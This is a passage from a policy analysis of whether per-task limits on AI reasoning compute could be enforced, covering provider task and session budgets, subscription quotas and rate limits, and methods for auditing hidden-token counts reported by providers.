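| 2 | 7,800 | 2,800 | 4,000 | 6,800 | 88,200 |
| 3 | 13,000 | 1,200 | 6,000 | 7,200 | 81,000 |
| Total | 20,820 | 4,000 | 15,000 | 19,000 | |

The size of the audit therefore depends on which tokens are counted. The model generated 15,000 tokens. The budget fell by 19,000 because it also includes each tool result once. The customer sent about 20,820 tokens because the second and third requests repeated everything before them. Adding the input and output in the usage records would give about 35,800.

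For a task this short, the choice hardly matters. For a long one it decides the outcome. Suppose a loop has n requests, the model generates g tokens in each, and a tool result of r tokens follows every request except the last. Ignoring the short opening instruction:

tokens generated = n × g

tokens counted against the budget = n × g + (n − 1) × r

tokens sent = (g + r) × n × (n − 1) / 2

In Anthropic's audit, g averages 5,000 and r averages 2,000. At that rate, over 100 requests, the model would generate 500,000 tokens, the budget would fall by 698,000, and the customer would send about 34.7 million. The audit would stay within a limit of a million tokens if the limit applied to tokens generated or to the fall in the budget, but the tokens sent would be almost 35 times that limit.

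Anthropic's own count is a sensible compromise for lawmakers to consider. It counts the same text only once, while the number of tokens sent counts it repeatedly. It also includes the new material the model reads, which a count of output alone leaves out. However, it treats a token of tool output like a token of thinking, so a loop that reads several long documents could use up its allowance with very little reasoning.

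### When a new budget starts

To add up a task's usage, the provider also has to know where the task begins and ends. Anthropic's task budget covers everything the model does in response to one user message, however many requests that takes. A message that returns a tool result continues the same task, and any other message starts a new task with a fresh budget.

The rule is easy for software to apply, but it only loosely matches what a person would call a task. In Anthropic's example, a model stops because its budget has run out, the user types "Continue", and the model gets a new budget for the same work. But if the customer's software attaches the words "Also check the Dockerfile" to a tool result, they count as part of the current loop, even though they add to the assignment. The same words would have started a new budget if the user had sent them separately after the report.

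The reset is currently incomplete because the countdown still counts text from earlier loops while it remains in the conversation. A follow-up to the audit would therefore probably start the countdown at about 81,000 tokens instead of 100,000. But the customer can remove the earlier text or start again with a summary.

Long loops routinely involve what developers call compaction, replacing the older part of a conversation with a summary, because a model can take in only so much text at once. If Anthropic's servers do the summarising in the middle of a loop, the tokens already spent still count. If the customer's software does it, the servers have no record of those tokens, so the customer is supposed to report how many are left. A customer who has spent 45,000 tokens of a 128,000-token budget would enter 83,000. If the customer enters nothing, the figure goes back to the full 128,000.

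Letting customers report their own use is adequate for pacing a model, since they gain nothing by misleading their own agent. If the budget served as a legal limit, however, the people subject to the limit would be the ones reporting their use. They could also ask for more, because the budget is a setting on each request and Anthropic lets customers raise it halfway through a task.

Task budgets are also still in beta, and they do not work in Anthropic's coding agent (Claude Code) or its hosted agent sessions.

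### Session budgets

Anthropic offers a firmer limit for hosted sessions. In its Managed Agents service, the company runs the agentic loop itself, so it sees every request in a session. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that customers could set "a hard cap on the session's spend", in dollars.

According to Anthropic's *Session budgets*, the platform enforces the cap by keeping a running total of what the session has consumed at public list prices, including model tokens, web searches at a cent each and running time at eight cents an hour. It compares this total with the budget before each request to the model. Once the total has reached the budget, the platform sends no further requests and the session pauses. The paused session rejects new instructions but still accepts the results of tool calls already under way.

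This session budget comes much closer to a per-task ceiling than any of the other controls, and the stop does not depend on the model's behavior. Agents working in parallel within the session, which Anthropic calls threads, share one budget with any second model they consult for advice. The platform prices each model's tokens at that model's own rate, so customers can't avoid the limit by switching to a cheaper model that provides more tokens for the same money.

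A session can exceed its cap because the platform checks only between requests, so a request that starts just under the cap runs to completion. In Anthropic's example, a session with a budget of 50 cents pauses at 53 cents. The overshoot could be much larger. If that session stood at 49 cents and its last request generated 128,000 tokens on Claude Opus 5.5, the output alone would cost $2.56 and bring the total to $3.05, six times the budget. Each parallel thread can add one such request. The excess would hardly matter for a cap of hundreds of dollars, but it would matter for a low one.

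A session budget differs from a legal ceiling mainly in that the customer can raise or remove it after the session reaches the limit. The session keeps its files and conversation. Anthropic writes in a tutorial, "Raise the cap and the work continues from where it stopped." Work resumes automatically, without anyone's permission, as long as the new budget exceeds what the session has already used.

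The budget is also optional, and a customer can attach one only when creating the session. Customers who schedule an agent to run repeatedly can set a budget on the schedule, but the platform applies it to each run separately. With a budget of $20 and one run a day, the agent could spend $600 in a month on what may well be a single continuing project.

Customers who run agentic loops on their own machines can get similar protection from their own software. Docker's *Budget* describes caps on the money, tokens or working time of a whole run, counting every agent's use. The software from Docker, a company that makes tools for running programs, stops the run when it crosses any of these limits and reports which one. Runs have no budget by default.

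Software of this kind can monitor the whole loop, including requests to models from different companies. But the customer owns it and can switch the limit off. A provider controls its own meter, but when the customer runs the loop, the provider receives only separate requests. Hosted sessions are the exception because the provider runs both the loop and the meter.

### What would make a stop binding

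To turn a session budget into a legal ceiling, Anthropic would first have to give every session a budget and prevent customers from removing it or raising it above the legal limit. Customers could still choose a lower budget. This would be a small technical change, since the platform already rejects some updates, such as a new budget below what the session has spent.

Companies already separate the person who uses the model from the person who sets the limit. Anthropic's gateway for organisations checks a developer's spending for the day or another period before each request, and refuses the request if the developer is over the cap. In another of its products, according to Anthropic, Claude stops when it reaches the organisation's spend limit, and the user has to ask an administrator to raise it. A law would give the administrator's role to the provider or a public authority. Both of Anthropic's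 limits total spending over a period, as usage quotas on ordinary accounts do, so they don't show how to total the compute used on a single task.

Enforcing a limit is harder for loops that run in the customer's own software than for hosted sessions, where the provider already has a running total. For these loops, the provider would have to keep a total on its servers and link each request to it, probably through an identifier that the customer's software sends every time. Rebuilding the count from the conversation, as a task budget largely does, would not be enough. A customer could send the same conversation ten times and keep the best of the ten continuations. Each copy contains only its own history, so its count would leave out the other nine.

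A task identifier would help with customers who use it honestly, but a customer who wanted a fresh allowance could start a new identifier and paste in a summary of the work so far. The provider could look for requests with similar content and add up their usage, but it would sometimes group requests wrongly, and it would have to examine what customers write.

The provider would also need a rule about new messages. If each message brought a new allowance, typing "Continue" would defeat the limit. If the whole conversation shared one allowance, someone who asked unrelated questions in it for a month would eventually reach the limit without ever setting a large task. A shared allowance seems clearly better for a trigger, because a mistake would only produce an unnecessary report. For a ceiling, it would stop harmless work, and the law would need a way for customers to show that they had started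 a new task.

The overshoot is easier to deal with. Before each request, the provider could set the output cap to whatever remains of the task's allowance. If a task had 10,000 output tokens left, the next request could generate no more than 10,000. With several threads, the provider would have to divide the remainder among them in advance. The exact stop that already exists for each request would then enforce the total for the task.

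Stopping a model exactly at its limit can do damage. An agent cut off halfway through moving a company's files may leave them in a worse state than if it had never started. The task budget's countdown would help, even though it is only advisory. If it reached zero somewhat before the legal limit, the model would have a chance to finish its current step and report what remained, and the provider would rarely have to cut it off.

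## Premium tiers, plan allowances and rate limits

Customers choose most of the settings that limit a model's work, but providers also impose usage quotas, which limit what an account may use in a given period. Chat subscribers get a plan allowance, and developers whose software sends requests directly to a model get a rate limit. Providers also reserve some of their most compute-intensive modes for customers on more expensive plans. These restrictions do not necessarily mean that providers already cap reasoning, or that a law would only have to set the level of the cap.

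Ansari's point that providers can adjust quotas without new infrastructure supports that view. But a quota covers everything an account does in a minute, five hours or a week, and a single task can use a tiny part or all of it. Providers also revise their quotas often, for reasons that have little to do with safety.

### The $200 plan and the first weekly limits

OpenAI limited access to its reasoning models from the start. San Diego State University's *Comparison of ChatGPT Plans*, from the time of o1, lists a $20 plan with limited access to o1, an education plan with 50 o1 messages a week, and a $200 plan with unlimited access. Only the $200 plan included o1's pro mode. Ord took the tenfold difference in price as a sign that users with more money would now get more capable AI.

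OpenAI's limits for its next generation of models depended partly on reasoning effort. In 2025, subscribers to the $20 plan could send 100 messages a week to o3, 300 a day to the smaller o4-mini, and 100 a day to o4-mini-high, which was the same model as o4-mini set to a higher reasoning effort.

Other companies followed with similar plans and limits. Google launched AI Ultra in May 2025 at $250 a month and sold access through it to Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini explores several ideas in parallel. Anthropic added weekly limits to its Claude plans that August, after some subscribers had run its coding agent around the clock.

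### What the current plans unlock

ChatGPT now has six personal plans, including the free one. The table takes prices from OpenAI's *Codex Pricing* and *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, and thinking levels from its *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. The last column draws on OpenAI's *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex*. It covers Work, which is for longer assignments, and Codex, which is for programming. Both products run agentic loops.

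| Plan | Price per month | Highest thinking level in chat | Allowance for Work and Codex |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Think, on a cheaper model | Codex only |
| Go | $8 | Think, on a cheaper model | Codex only |
| Plus | $20 | High | Five-hour and weekly limits |
| Pro 100 | $100 | Pro | Weekly limit |
| Pro 200 | $200 | Pro | Larger weekly limit |
| Pro 500 | $500 | Pro | Largest weekly limit |

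OpenAI restricts reasoning effort by plan. Plus subscribers cannot select Extra High, the highest level on the GPT-6 Sol model, or the Pro level, which runs on the more capable GPT-6 Astra. All three Pro plans unlock the same levels, but the two that cost more than $100 add a larger allowance and a faster service called Ultrafast. When OpenAI introduced the $100 plan in April, The Next Web (2026) likewise found that it differed from the $200 plan in volume, not capability.

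OpenAI's most compute-intensive mode has become easier to get. It cost $200 a month at the time of o1, and a personal subscriber now pays $100. Companies can also get it through ChatGPT Business. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*, a Standard seat includes 15 Pro messages a month and a Premium seat 50 a week.

OpenAI tells subscribers that the allowance for Work and Codex "does not correspond to a fixed number of messages or tasks". It estimates that a Plus subscriber can send 5 to 45 messages to GPT-6 Astra in five hours, or 350 to 3,000 to the much cheaper GPT-6 Luna. The ranges are wide because a subscriber can use a message to ask for anything from a small correction to a long investigation.

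The estimates suggest that OpenAI gives each model a different weight. Subscribers get about 70 times as many messages with Luna as with Astra, and in its list prices for large organisations, OpenAI charges 100 times as much for Astra's tokens as for Luna's. On the $500 plan, Ultrafast uses up the GPT-6 Astra allowance at eight times the standard rate, so a job that would normally take 1% of the week's allowance takes 8%, even if the model writes the same tokens. Ultrafast may well tie up more hardware, but the computation per token is much the same.

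In late November, OpenAI began to merge Chat and Work for some Pro subscribers, who now have one allowance for both. The shared allowance will cover Plus, Pro and Business, according to Le Monde Informatique's *OpenAI fusionne ChatGPT et Work autour d'un quota commun de tokens*. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI合并ChatGPT聊天与工作模式* (2026) adds that OpenAI planned a wider rollout in December and that conversations at the Instant level would remain unlimited. OpenAI expected most people to reach their limits no more often than before, but said a few heavy users might run out sooner.

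Anthropic's prices are similar. In April, *The New Codex Subscription Landscape* (Vaughan, 2026) listed Claude Pro at $20 a month and two Max plans at $100 and $200, named 5x and 20x after the amount of use they include. All three had a usage window of roughly five hours.

Large organisations often have no fixed allowance. OpenAI's *Flexible pricing for the Enterprise and Team plan* describes a pool of credits shared across the organisation, with no cap on any one person unless an administrator sets one. Anthropic's Claude Tag lets employees assign work to Claude in the messaging service Slack. Anthropic's *Set a spend limit* warns organisations that pay for Claude Tag by invoice that their bill has "no upper bound" until they choose a limit. Customers who can afford the largest tasks may therefore face the fewest quotas.

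### Rate limits and the size of a task

Developers can use a model without a subscription by connecting their software to it through an application programming interface (API) and paying for the tokens they use. They can request high effort without buying an expensive plan, and OpenAI also sells its pro mode through the API. Someone on the $20 plan who wants one very thorough answer can buy 100,000 tokens of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning there for about $5. The plan therefore limits what subscribers can select in ChatGPT but does little to stop anyone with a payment card from using high-compute reasoning.

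API customers have rate limits instead of plan allowances. These cap the requests an account can send each minute and the tokens it can send and receive. Providers usually sort accounts into usage tiers and raise the limits as an account spends more. In May 2026, Anthropic's request limits ranged from 50 to 4,000 a minute, depending on the tier. Even the lowest limit allows 72,000 requests a day.

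Exceeding a rate limit slows a task down but does not end it. The provider rejects the request, and the customer's software normally sends it again a little later. In Claude Tag, which has similar limits, Claude tells the user how long to wait, usually a few seconds. Anthropic doesn't charge for the rejected request, and raising the organisation's spend limit doesn't shorten the wait.

The total a task can use therefore depends on how long it runs:

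maximum output = tokens allowed per minute × minutes

An account limited to 100,000 output tokens a minute can generate 144 million in a day and use them all on one problem. On GPT-6.2 Astra, that output would cost $5,760, almost three times the budget that McFadyen and colleagues set for their hacking exercises.

Suppose a government wanted to keep every task below 10 million output tokens using a rate limit. To keep an account from exceeding that amount in a day, the provider would have to limit it to about 6,900 tokens a minute. For a company with 1,000 employees on one account, that is about seven tokens a minute each, or roughly one short sentence. The same limit might not affect a single agent at all. An agent generating 100 tokens a second would use 6,000 a minute, which is within the limit, and would pass 10 million after about 28 hours.

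A limit low enough to stop one large task would make the account useless for ordinary business, and a patient user could still get around it. Rate limits mainly restrict parallel work. They would slow someone trying to run hundreds of attempts at once, but that person could continue the next day.

Plan allowances that count messages have a related problem, because a quick question uses as much of the allowance as a difficult research problem. A Business Standard seat's 15 Pro messages a month could go to either. The difference in compute may have grown in October, when OpenAI began to let GPT-6 Pro assign parts of a task to several agents in parallel, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). The Ultra setting in Work and Codex is similar. OpenAI says it uses maximum reasoning and may run additional agents, so its cost depends on all the tokens those agents produce.

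ChatGPT Business can add reasoning to a question when the user has selected Instant, and OpenAI warns that this may count against the reasoning allowance. Some subscribers may therefore use up their allowance without asking for much reasoning.

At the other extreme, some of the longest tasks have not counted towards plan allowances at all. On 29 September, OpenAI introduced dots, always-on agents that keep working towards a goal between conversations. For the first month, OpenAI did not deduct their work from eligible subscribers' allowances, and at the end of October it extended generous limits for dots (McNeal, 2026, *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits*). This makes sense as a way to attract people to a new product, but a regulator who relied on plan allowances would have had no limit on the long, unsupervised tasks that a per-task rule would be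 meant to cover.

### Why providers change their quotas

Providers set quotas mainly because they lack the computing capacity to let everyone use as much as they like. In April 2026, Digital Today reported that Microsoft's GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, had stopped accepting new subscribers to its Student, Pro and Pro+ plans. Anthropic was testing limits on access to its coding agent for people on cheaper plans. Demand for reasoning had risen sharply, and analysts doubted that existing subscriptions could support it.

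Flat monthly fees make the shortage worse, because a subscriber pays nothing extra for another hour of work. At GPT-6 Astra's list price, a $20 subscription would cover 400,000 output tokens and a $200 subscription would cover 4 million. A few long agentic loops can use more than that. The plans can still make money, because the list price is probably well above OpenAI's cost and many subscribers use little of their allowance. Without a quota, though, a small number of heavy users could cost OpenAI more than they pay.

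Quotas also help limit abuse. OpenAI forbids subscribers to share passwords, resell access or extract data automatically, and even its "unlimited" features have safeguards against such use. Of the commercial purposes of quotas, limiting abuse is the closest to a regulator's, since it concerns what customers do as well as how much they use. But it mostly concerns many people or programs using one account rather than a single very demanding question.

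Because these reasons are commercial, the limits change with supply, competition and customers' complaints. OpenAI removed the five-hour limits on Work and Codex after releasing GPT-5.6. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Bad news* that OpenAI brought them back on 25 August for Plus subscribers, but not Pro subscribers, to manage its computing resources.

In early September, OpenAI compensated subscribers for the late launch of GPT-6 Astra with extra resets, which restore a used allowance. On 3 September and again the next day, eligible subscribers received a reset they could save for later. An automatic reset followed on 7 September. A subscriber who used all three at the right moments could have gone through four weekly allowances in about a week.

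The largest reversal came that autumn. Constantin (2026), in *‘A new renaissance of creativity’*, reported on 29 September that OpenAI would halve usage on the $200 plan from 30 October and was introducing the $500 plan. Subscribers objected, and on 29 October OpenAI cancelled the cut and doubled the Work and Codex allowances on the $100 and $500 plans. Subscribers to the $200 plan who had been on a lower allowance also had it doubled. OpenAI had changed its mind about what its customers would accept, though nobody had shown in those four weeks that large tasks had become safer.

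Companies also disagree about how to treat use by software. According to reports in May, Anthropic was creating a separate allowance for requests sent under Claude plans by programs rather than people. In September, OpenAI began a limited preview in which subscribers can let other companies' apps use their ChatGPT allowance and set a limit for each app. Anthropic's approach is more useful to a regulator because it shows that a provider can distinguish automated use and ration it separately. But automated use ranges from sorting email to months of research, so a separate quota doesn't isolate a large task.

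If a law had tied its limit to the providers' own quotas at the start of 2026, the limit would have become looser or stricter several times that year without any decision by a legislature. A fixed legal limit would avoid that, but companies would lose some of their freedom to respond to shortages and competition. They might accept a limit far above their normal quotas, but a low one would directly restrict what they sell.

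### Limits that customers can pay to lift

When subscribers reach a quota, they can often pay to continue. OpenAI sells credits for further use of Work and Codex, as well as resets that immediately restore both the five-hour and the weekly allowance. Since August 2025, Anthropic has let Team and Enterprise users buy extra usage, according to its *Release notes* (2026). Subscribers can also move to a more expensive plan or use the API.

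Running out of credits does not always stop work already under way. OpenAI's *Using Credits for Flexible Usage in ChatGPT (Personal plans)* explains that if several tasks run at once, one can start while the balance is positive and finish after the others have used it up. The balance then becomes negative, and the next purchase pays off the debt. This is reasonable for a company that expects to collect the money later, but it would be strange in a safety limit.

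Other quotas move users to a weaker model instead of cutting them off. When subscribers to the $200 plan reach their weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro, OpenAI switches them to an older model at medium effort. A law could use the same approach, so that a user who reached a ceiling could continue with less capable help instead of losing the work. But the older model might be good enough to finish a dangerous task if the stronger one had already solved the hard part.

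Pricing does discourage some misuse. Charging by volume, for example, makes it less profitable to send millions of fraudulent messages. Price matters much less to the weapon-seeker in Ord's example, who has only a few tasks to pay for. Ten million output tokens from GPT-6.2 Astra cost $400, which might deter a student working on a harmless mathematics problem but would hardly deter a serious attacker.

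A quota that anyone can pay to lift selects people by budget and patience, which are poor indicators of whether they are dangerous. It can still support a safety rule in a smaller way, because buying credits or a larger plan creates a payment record, and a provider could check the customer's identity at the time of purchase. The protection for the public would then come from the check, and the price would only determine when it happened.

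### Selective access to high-compute modes

Supporters of using providers' systems to enforce compute limits could accept all this and still argue that the tiers show providers can give one customer a high-compute mode and refuse it to another, millions of times a day, without disrupting the service. On this view, a law could replace payment with a different condition, such as an identity check or official approval, and leave the rest of the system as it is.

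Since July, administrators of Claude Enterprise plans have been able to choose which models and effort levels each user can access, according to Anthropic. OpenAI also separates access from payment for usage. Buying credits doesn't unlock Ultrafast on the $100 plan, or any model that a user's plan excludes.

Some specialised models already require approval as well as payment. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Rosalind Research, a life sciences model, only to organisations it has approved. Customers approved for the related Discovery model need separate approval for Research. Daybreak Red, one of OpenAI's cybersecurity models, also requires its own approval. Misuse in these areas could do serious harm, and the companies that want access evidently tolerate the extra step.

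The reply is therefore right that a government could require approval before anyone used Pro, Ultra or max. Providers could probably enforce the rule on their own services within months. It would have to cover the API as well as the subscription plans, or customers would switch from the plans to the API.

However, restricting who can use a mode does not limit how much computation goes into a task. A user without access to Pro can run a lower level many times, compare the answers and continue from the best one, and approved users could use as much computation as they liked. Selective access works best when a particular model or mode is dangerous in itself, such as a model trained for cyberattacks, and less well when the danger comes from the combined computation of many ordinary requests.

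OpenAI has a count, separate from its quotas, that comes closer to measuring a task. The Codex desktop app lists recent chats with the credits each has used. According to OpenAI, each total covers the whole life of the chat, including work by any subagents, which are additional agents that the main agent gives parts of a job. A provider that can show this figure could also compare it with a legal limit. The total would continue across five-hour windows and weekly resets, and buying more credits would not reset it. But opening a new chat would start a new total, just as a new task identifier would.

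## Whether a regulator could check the provider's count

The company that runs a model supplies every count of its hidden reasoning, including the credit total that Codex shows for a chat. Premise 3 holds only if a regulator can check these figures independently.

### A number without the text behind it

People outside the provider can recount the tokens in a visible answer if they have the model's tokenizer, but they can't do this for hidden reasoning, because the customer gets a summary at most. If a usage record lists 9,000 reasoning tokens, the customer has nothing to compare the figure with.

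These counts can be wrong even when the provider is honest. A post on Google's developer forum, *Why are reasoning_tokens for openai/gpt-oss-120b-maas always returned as 0?*, describes a recording failure from November 2025. A developer sent the same question to Google's hosted copy of gpt-oss-120b at low effort and again at high effort. The responses included the model's reasoning as readable text, one short sentence at low effort and several paragraphs at high effort, but both usage records listed zero reasoning tokens. The output totals, 612 and 2,067 tokens, probably did include the reasoning.

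The developer could see the mistake because gpt-oss-120b shows its reasoning. On a closed model, a count of zero beside a large output total would still look odd, but a count that was 20% too low would look normal.

### Who gains from a false count

A provider paid by the token earns more by overcounting. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) describes two ways to do it: reporting a higher number, or adding worthless text to the hidden reasoning. At GPT-6.2 Astra's price, adding 10% to a count of a million tokens would add $4 to the bill for almost no computation. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) points out that competition can strengthen the temptation. A dishonest provider can advertise a lower price per token, attract customers from honest rivals, and make up the difference by overcounting.

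A legal ceiling would reverse the incentive for the largest tasks, giving providers a reason to undercount. Suppose the limit is 10 million output tokens and a customer's task needs 15 million. An honest provider has to stop at the limit and loses $200 in sales at Astra's price. A provider that counts only two of every three tokens can finish the job and report exactly 10 million. If crossing the limit instead triggered a report by the provider and an identity check on the customer, undercounting would let them avoid both.

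A provider could overcount on small tasks and undercount on a few large ones, so that its total looked about right. Researchers have concentrated on overcounting, mostly in simulations. Their results show what a dishonest provider could do but don't establish whether the large companies are doing it.

### Fingerprints of hidden reasoning

If providers published the reasoning, a regulator could easily count its tokens, but competitors could use the text to train similar models. *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to check the count while keeping most of the text secret.

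The provider divides the reasoning into blocks of, for example, 256 tokens. It uses software chosen by the auditor to turn each token and each block into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of each token's embedding. The provider combines these hashes in pairs, in a structure called a Merkle tree, until one is left, and sends that one to the auditor. Changing any token afterwards would change the final hash, so the provider is committed to one sequence of tokens.

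The auditor first opens 30% of the blocks and examines 10% of the tokens in each. It checks their hashes against the final hash, then uses two small neural networks to check whether the tokens fit their block and whether the block is relevant to the answer. If the sample fails, the auditor opens another block, and it flags the provider only if it has opened every block without a pass.

The best version detected an average of 94.7% of cases when the provider had added three fake tokens for every real one. When fakes amounted to only 10%, it detected 40.1%. The network that compares blocks with answers also misjudged about 12% of honest blocks, perhaps because real reasoning includes dead ends. The provider has to build the tree, hand over the samples, and disclose the original reasoning if it fails the audit.

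CoIn would be nearly useless against undercounting because its neural networks check for text that doesn't belong. If a provider left a third of the real reasoning out of the tree, the rest would still be genuine and would probably pass.

### Predicting how long the model thought

The same research group tried a different approach, called PALACE, in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025). The auditor sees only the customer's question, the answer and the reported count. A small language model estimates how many reasoning tokens such an answer should have taken, and the auditor flags reported counts that are too far from the estimate. The group tested PALACE on general, mathematical, coding and medical questions.

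The provider contributes mainly beforehand, by releasing sample questions with their full reasoning and answers, which the auditor uses to train the small model. A separate program sorts new questions by subject so that the auditor can use a version of the model trained for each subject.

Wang and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it was within 33% of the true number. The best versions were correct for 88% of general questions, 65% of coding questions, 64% of mathematics questions and 60% of medical questions. Errors partly cancelled out over many questions. For one model, the average error on mathematics was 31%, but the estimated total for the set was off by only 7%.

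Unlike CoIn, PALACE can in principle detect undercounting, because an auditor can flag a report that is too far below the estimate as well as one that is too far above it. But an auditor that tolerated a 33% difference would accept a report of 100,000 tokens for a task that used 149,000, even if its estimate were exactly right. Relying on totals would give the auditor a more accurate estimate, but it could miss a provider that undercounted only its largest tasks.

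The experiments also tested much shorter reasoning than a per-task limit would have to cover. The traces in CoIn's tests averaged about 4,300 tokens, and most general questions in PALACE's data took between 500 and 1,100. Nobody has shown that the token count of a two-week agentic loop can be predicted from its opening instruction and final report.

In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined both methods and a third, and concluded that audits based on evidence from the provider can discourage overcharging but can't guarantee an accurate count.

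### Tests for text that anyone can read

The token count can be disputed even when the text is visible, because a tokenizer's vocabulary allows several ways to split the same word. In an example from Artola Velasco and colleagues, a model writes "Damascus" as two tokens and the provider reports four. The customer sees the same word either way and cannot prove which split the model used.

They propose charging by the character instead, and prove that this kind of pricing removes the incentive to misreport the split. A provider could convert its prices as follows:

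price per character = price per token × average tokens per character

If a token averages four characters, $40 per million tokens becomes $10 per million characters. A legal limit could likewise count characters, or it could count tokens with one fixed tokenizer. The provider could then no longer raise or lower the count by choosing how to split the text. But an inspector would still need the text, so this doesn't solve the problem of hidden reasoning.

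If the law kept the model's own tokens as its unit, an auditor could use the statistical test that Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, developed. The auditor needs the visible text and access to the model's probabilities for each next token. From these it estimates how many tokens the model would normally use for that text, and it updates a running score after each answer:

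new score = old score × (1 + λ × (reported tokens − expected tokens))

The score starts at 1, and λ sets how strongly each answer affects it. The auditor flags the provider when the score passes 20, a threshold that keeps the chance of flagging an honest provider below 5%. In simulations with small open-weight models, the test caught dishonest providers within about 70 answers and never flagged an honest one.

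The formula also shows why this test would miss undercounting. With λ at 0.07, the value for one of the models, each report that is three tokens too high multiplies the score by 1.21, so the score passes 20 after 16 such answers. Real answers vary, so detection usually takes longer. Each report that is three tokens too low multiplies the score by 0.79, so it falls to about 0.02 after 16 answers, and a provider appears more honest the more it undercounts. An auditor could run a second test with the sign reversed, which should work about as well, but Hoque and colleagues warn that a two-sided test needs careful calibration to avoid false alarms.

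A provider can also overcharge while counting correctly, by secretly making the model write more than it needs to. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *The More It Says, the More You Pay* that several ways of doing this made answers at least ten times longer without making them much less accurate. Their audit needs no help from the provider. The auditor sends 20 questions in two versions, one of which also asks for a longer answer. An honest service writes considerably more when asked to, while a service that already pads its answers has little room to lengthen them.

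In experiments, this audit flagged providers 85.1% of the time on average, with the share of padded answers ranging from none to all. It also flagged 7 of 15 live services that resell access to GPT models. Chen and colleagues stress that these flags do not prove intent, since they could not see how the services were set up.

Padding matters less for a compute limit than it does to customers. The model did generate the extra tokens, so the count is accurate, and the customer reaches the limit sooner. A provider trying to stay under a ceiling would instead make its models more concise, which would be a legitimate way to comply.

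### Bills and accounts as a cross-check

Customers' bills seem an obvious way to check a provider's reports. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared what ten resellers charged for GPT-4o with the token counts they reported multiplied by their published prices. The two amounts matched for eight resellers. One of the others overcharged by 7.6%, and the other by 62.8%, billing $11.09 for use that should have cost $6.81.

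The method catches errors in price and arithmetic, but it would miss a false count that the reseller used consistently. A regulator therefore cannot confirm from the bill alone how many hidden tokens a model generated.

A bill is more useful when the provider also has to report to a regulator, because the provider has an incentive to report fewer tokens to the regulator but bill the customer for more. Take the task of 15 million tokens again, which costs $600 on GPT-6.2 Astra. If the provider reports 10 million tokens to the regulator but bills the customer $600, anyone who compares the two documents will find the missing 5 million. If it bills only $400 to keep the figures consistent, it gives away $200 of output.

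However, this only works for customers who pay by the token. A flat subscription has no bill for each task, and a provider's own staff may pay nothing. Customers who would complain about an overcharge also have good reason to keep quiet about an undercount that puts their task under a legal limit. The provider and customer could agree on a bill for 10 million tokens and move the other $200 into a consulting fee.

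A company's accounts are more likely to reveal general underreporting than to reveal a single hidden task. An auditor could compare reported tokens with revenue, electricity or hours of chip use, and might well notice if a fifth of the tokens were missing. A single task would be much harder to notice. Chen and colleagues cite the reseller OpenRouter's own figure of 25 trillion tokens a week, and a hidden task of five million tokens would be 0.00002% of that.

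Test purchases would provide evidence that bills and accounts don't. An inspector could open ordinary customer accounts, run tasks that require a known amount of visible writing, and check that the provider reports at least that many tokens. The provider couldn't easily tell these tasks from normal use. Records that customers saved earlier would also help, because the provider couldn't change them once an audit began. Neither method would expose a provider that undercounted only for a few trusted customers.

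### From audited logs to cryptographic proofs

Stronger checks range from inspecting a company's records to proving mathematically how a count came about.

| Check | What it can establish | What it can miss | Main cost | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audited logs | The stored reasoning has the reported length | Work left out of the log | Inspectors, storage and access to trade secrets | Possible now, with legal access |
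| Signed records | Nobody has altered a count since the provider signed it | A count that was false from the start | Small delays, plus storage | Working prototype |
| Attested hardware | An approved program produced the count | Work done on other machines | Special chips and trust in their makers | Chips on sale, token metering still experimental |
| Cryptographic proofs | The recorded computation produced the count | Computation that nobody recorded | Heavy computation to create each proof | Early prototype of limited scope |

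Audited logs are the simplest way to check the count. In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi proposes that providers declare the maximum reasoning budget for a single call, and that regulators verify it with signed specifications and audit-grade logs. An inspector with access to the stored reasoning could also recount the tokens directly, without the guesswork in CoIn and PALACE. Running the task again would be less useful, because models sample tokens partly at random and a second run could be much longer or shorter.

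The main obstacle is legal access. Artola Velasco and colleagues point to Article 74(13) of the EU's AI Act, which lets authorities see the source code of a high-risk system when other ways of checking the system have failed. This is a useful precedent, but source code doesn't contain the reasoning from a particular customer's task. A regulator would need a separate power to read that reasoning, and any private information in it would need to be protected.

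Signed records make logs harder to change later. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) describes a system called TokenProv. The customer first signs a request that sets limits on tokens, spending and the number of attempts. While an agent works on the request, its software, the reseller and the provider sign a record each time one of them passes on a call to the model. The provider adds a receipt with its token counts, including a separate count for reasoning. An auditor matches every accepted call with exactly one receipt, recalculates the bill and checks the total against the signed limits.

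TokenProv adds up all the calls made for one request, which is close to what a per-task limit would need. It can also reveal some undercounting, because if a call is missing from the bill, anyone who kept the signed record of its handover can produce that record. This doesn't work if the customer, the reseller and the provider all want to hide the call.

TokenProv's signed receipts add modest overhead. With them, five models ran at 94.4% to 107.4% of their normal throughput, and each request needed 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing outside the model. But a signature only identifies who reported a count. TokenProv needs either attested hardware or cryptographic proofs to show that the count is accurate.

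Attested hardware has a protected area, or enclave, that runs a program the hardware's operator can't secretly alter. The chip signs a statement identifying the program, and an outsider can verify it. In the cheapest version, the enclave only counts the tokens that pass through it. Hoque and colleagues consider this enough for visible text but not for hidden reasoning, because the provider controls what it sends to the enclave. The provider could add text the model never wrote or, under a cap, leave out text the model did write. Running the model itself inside the enclave would prevent both, since the same program would generate and count the tokens. Hoque and colleagues regard the cost at scale and the reliance on chip makers as open problems.

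A provider can prove its count cryptographically, without special chips. It commits to a record of the computation, then produces a proof that the computation followed the agreed rules and led to the reported count. The auditor can verify the proof without seeing the customer's text or the model's parameters. Creating the proof usually takes far more work than the computation it covers, which is why nobody does this routinely for large models.

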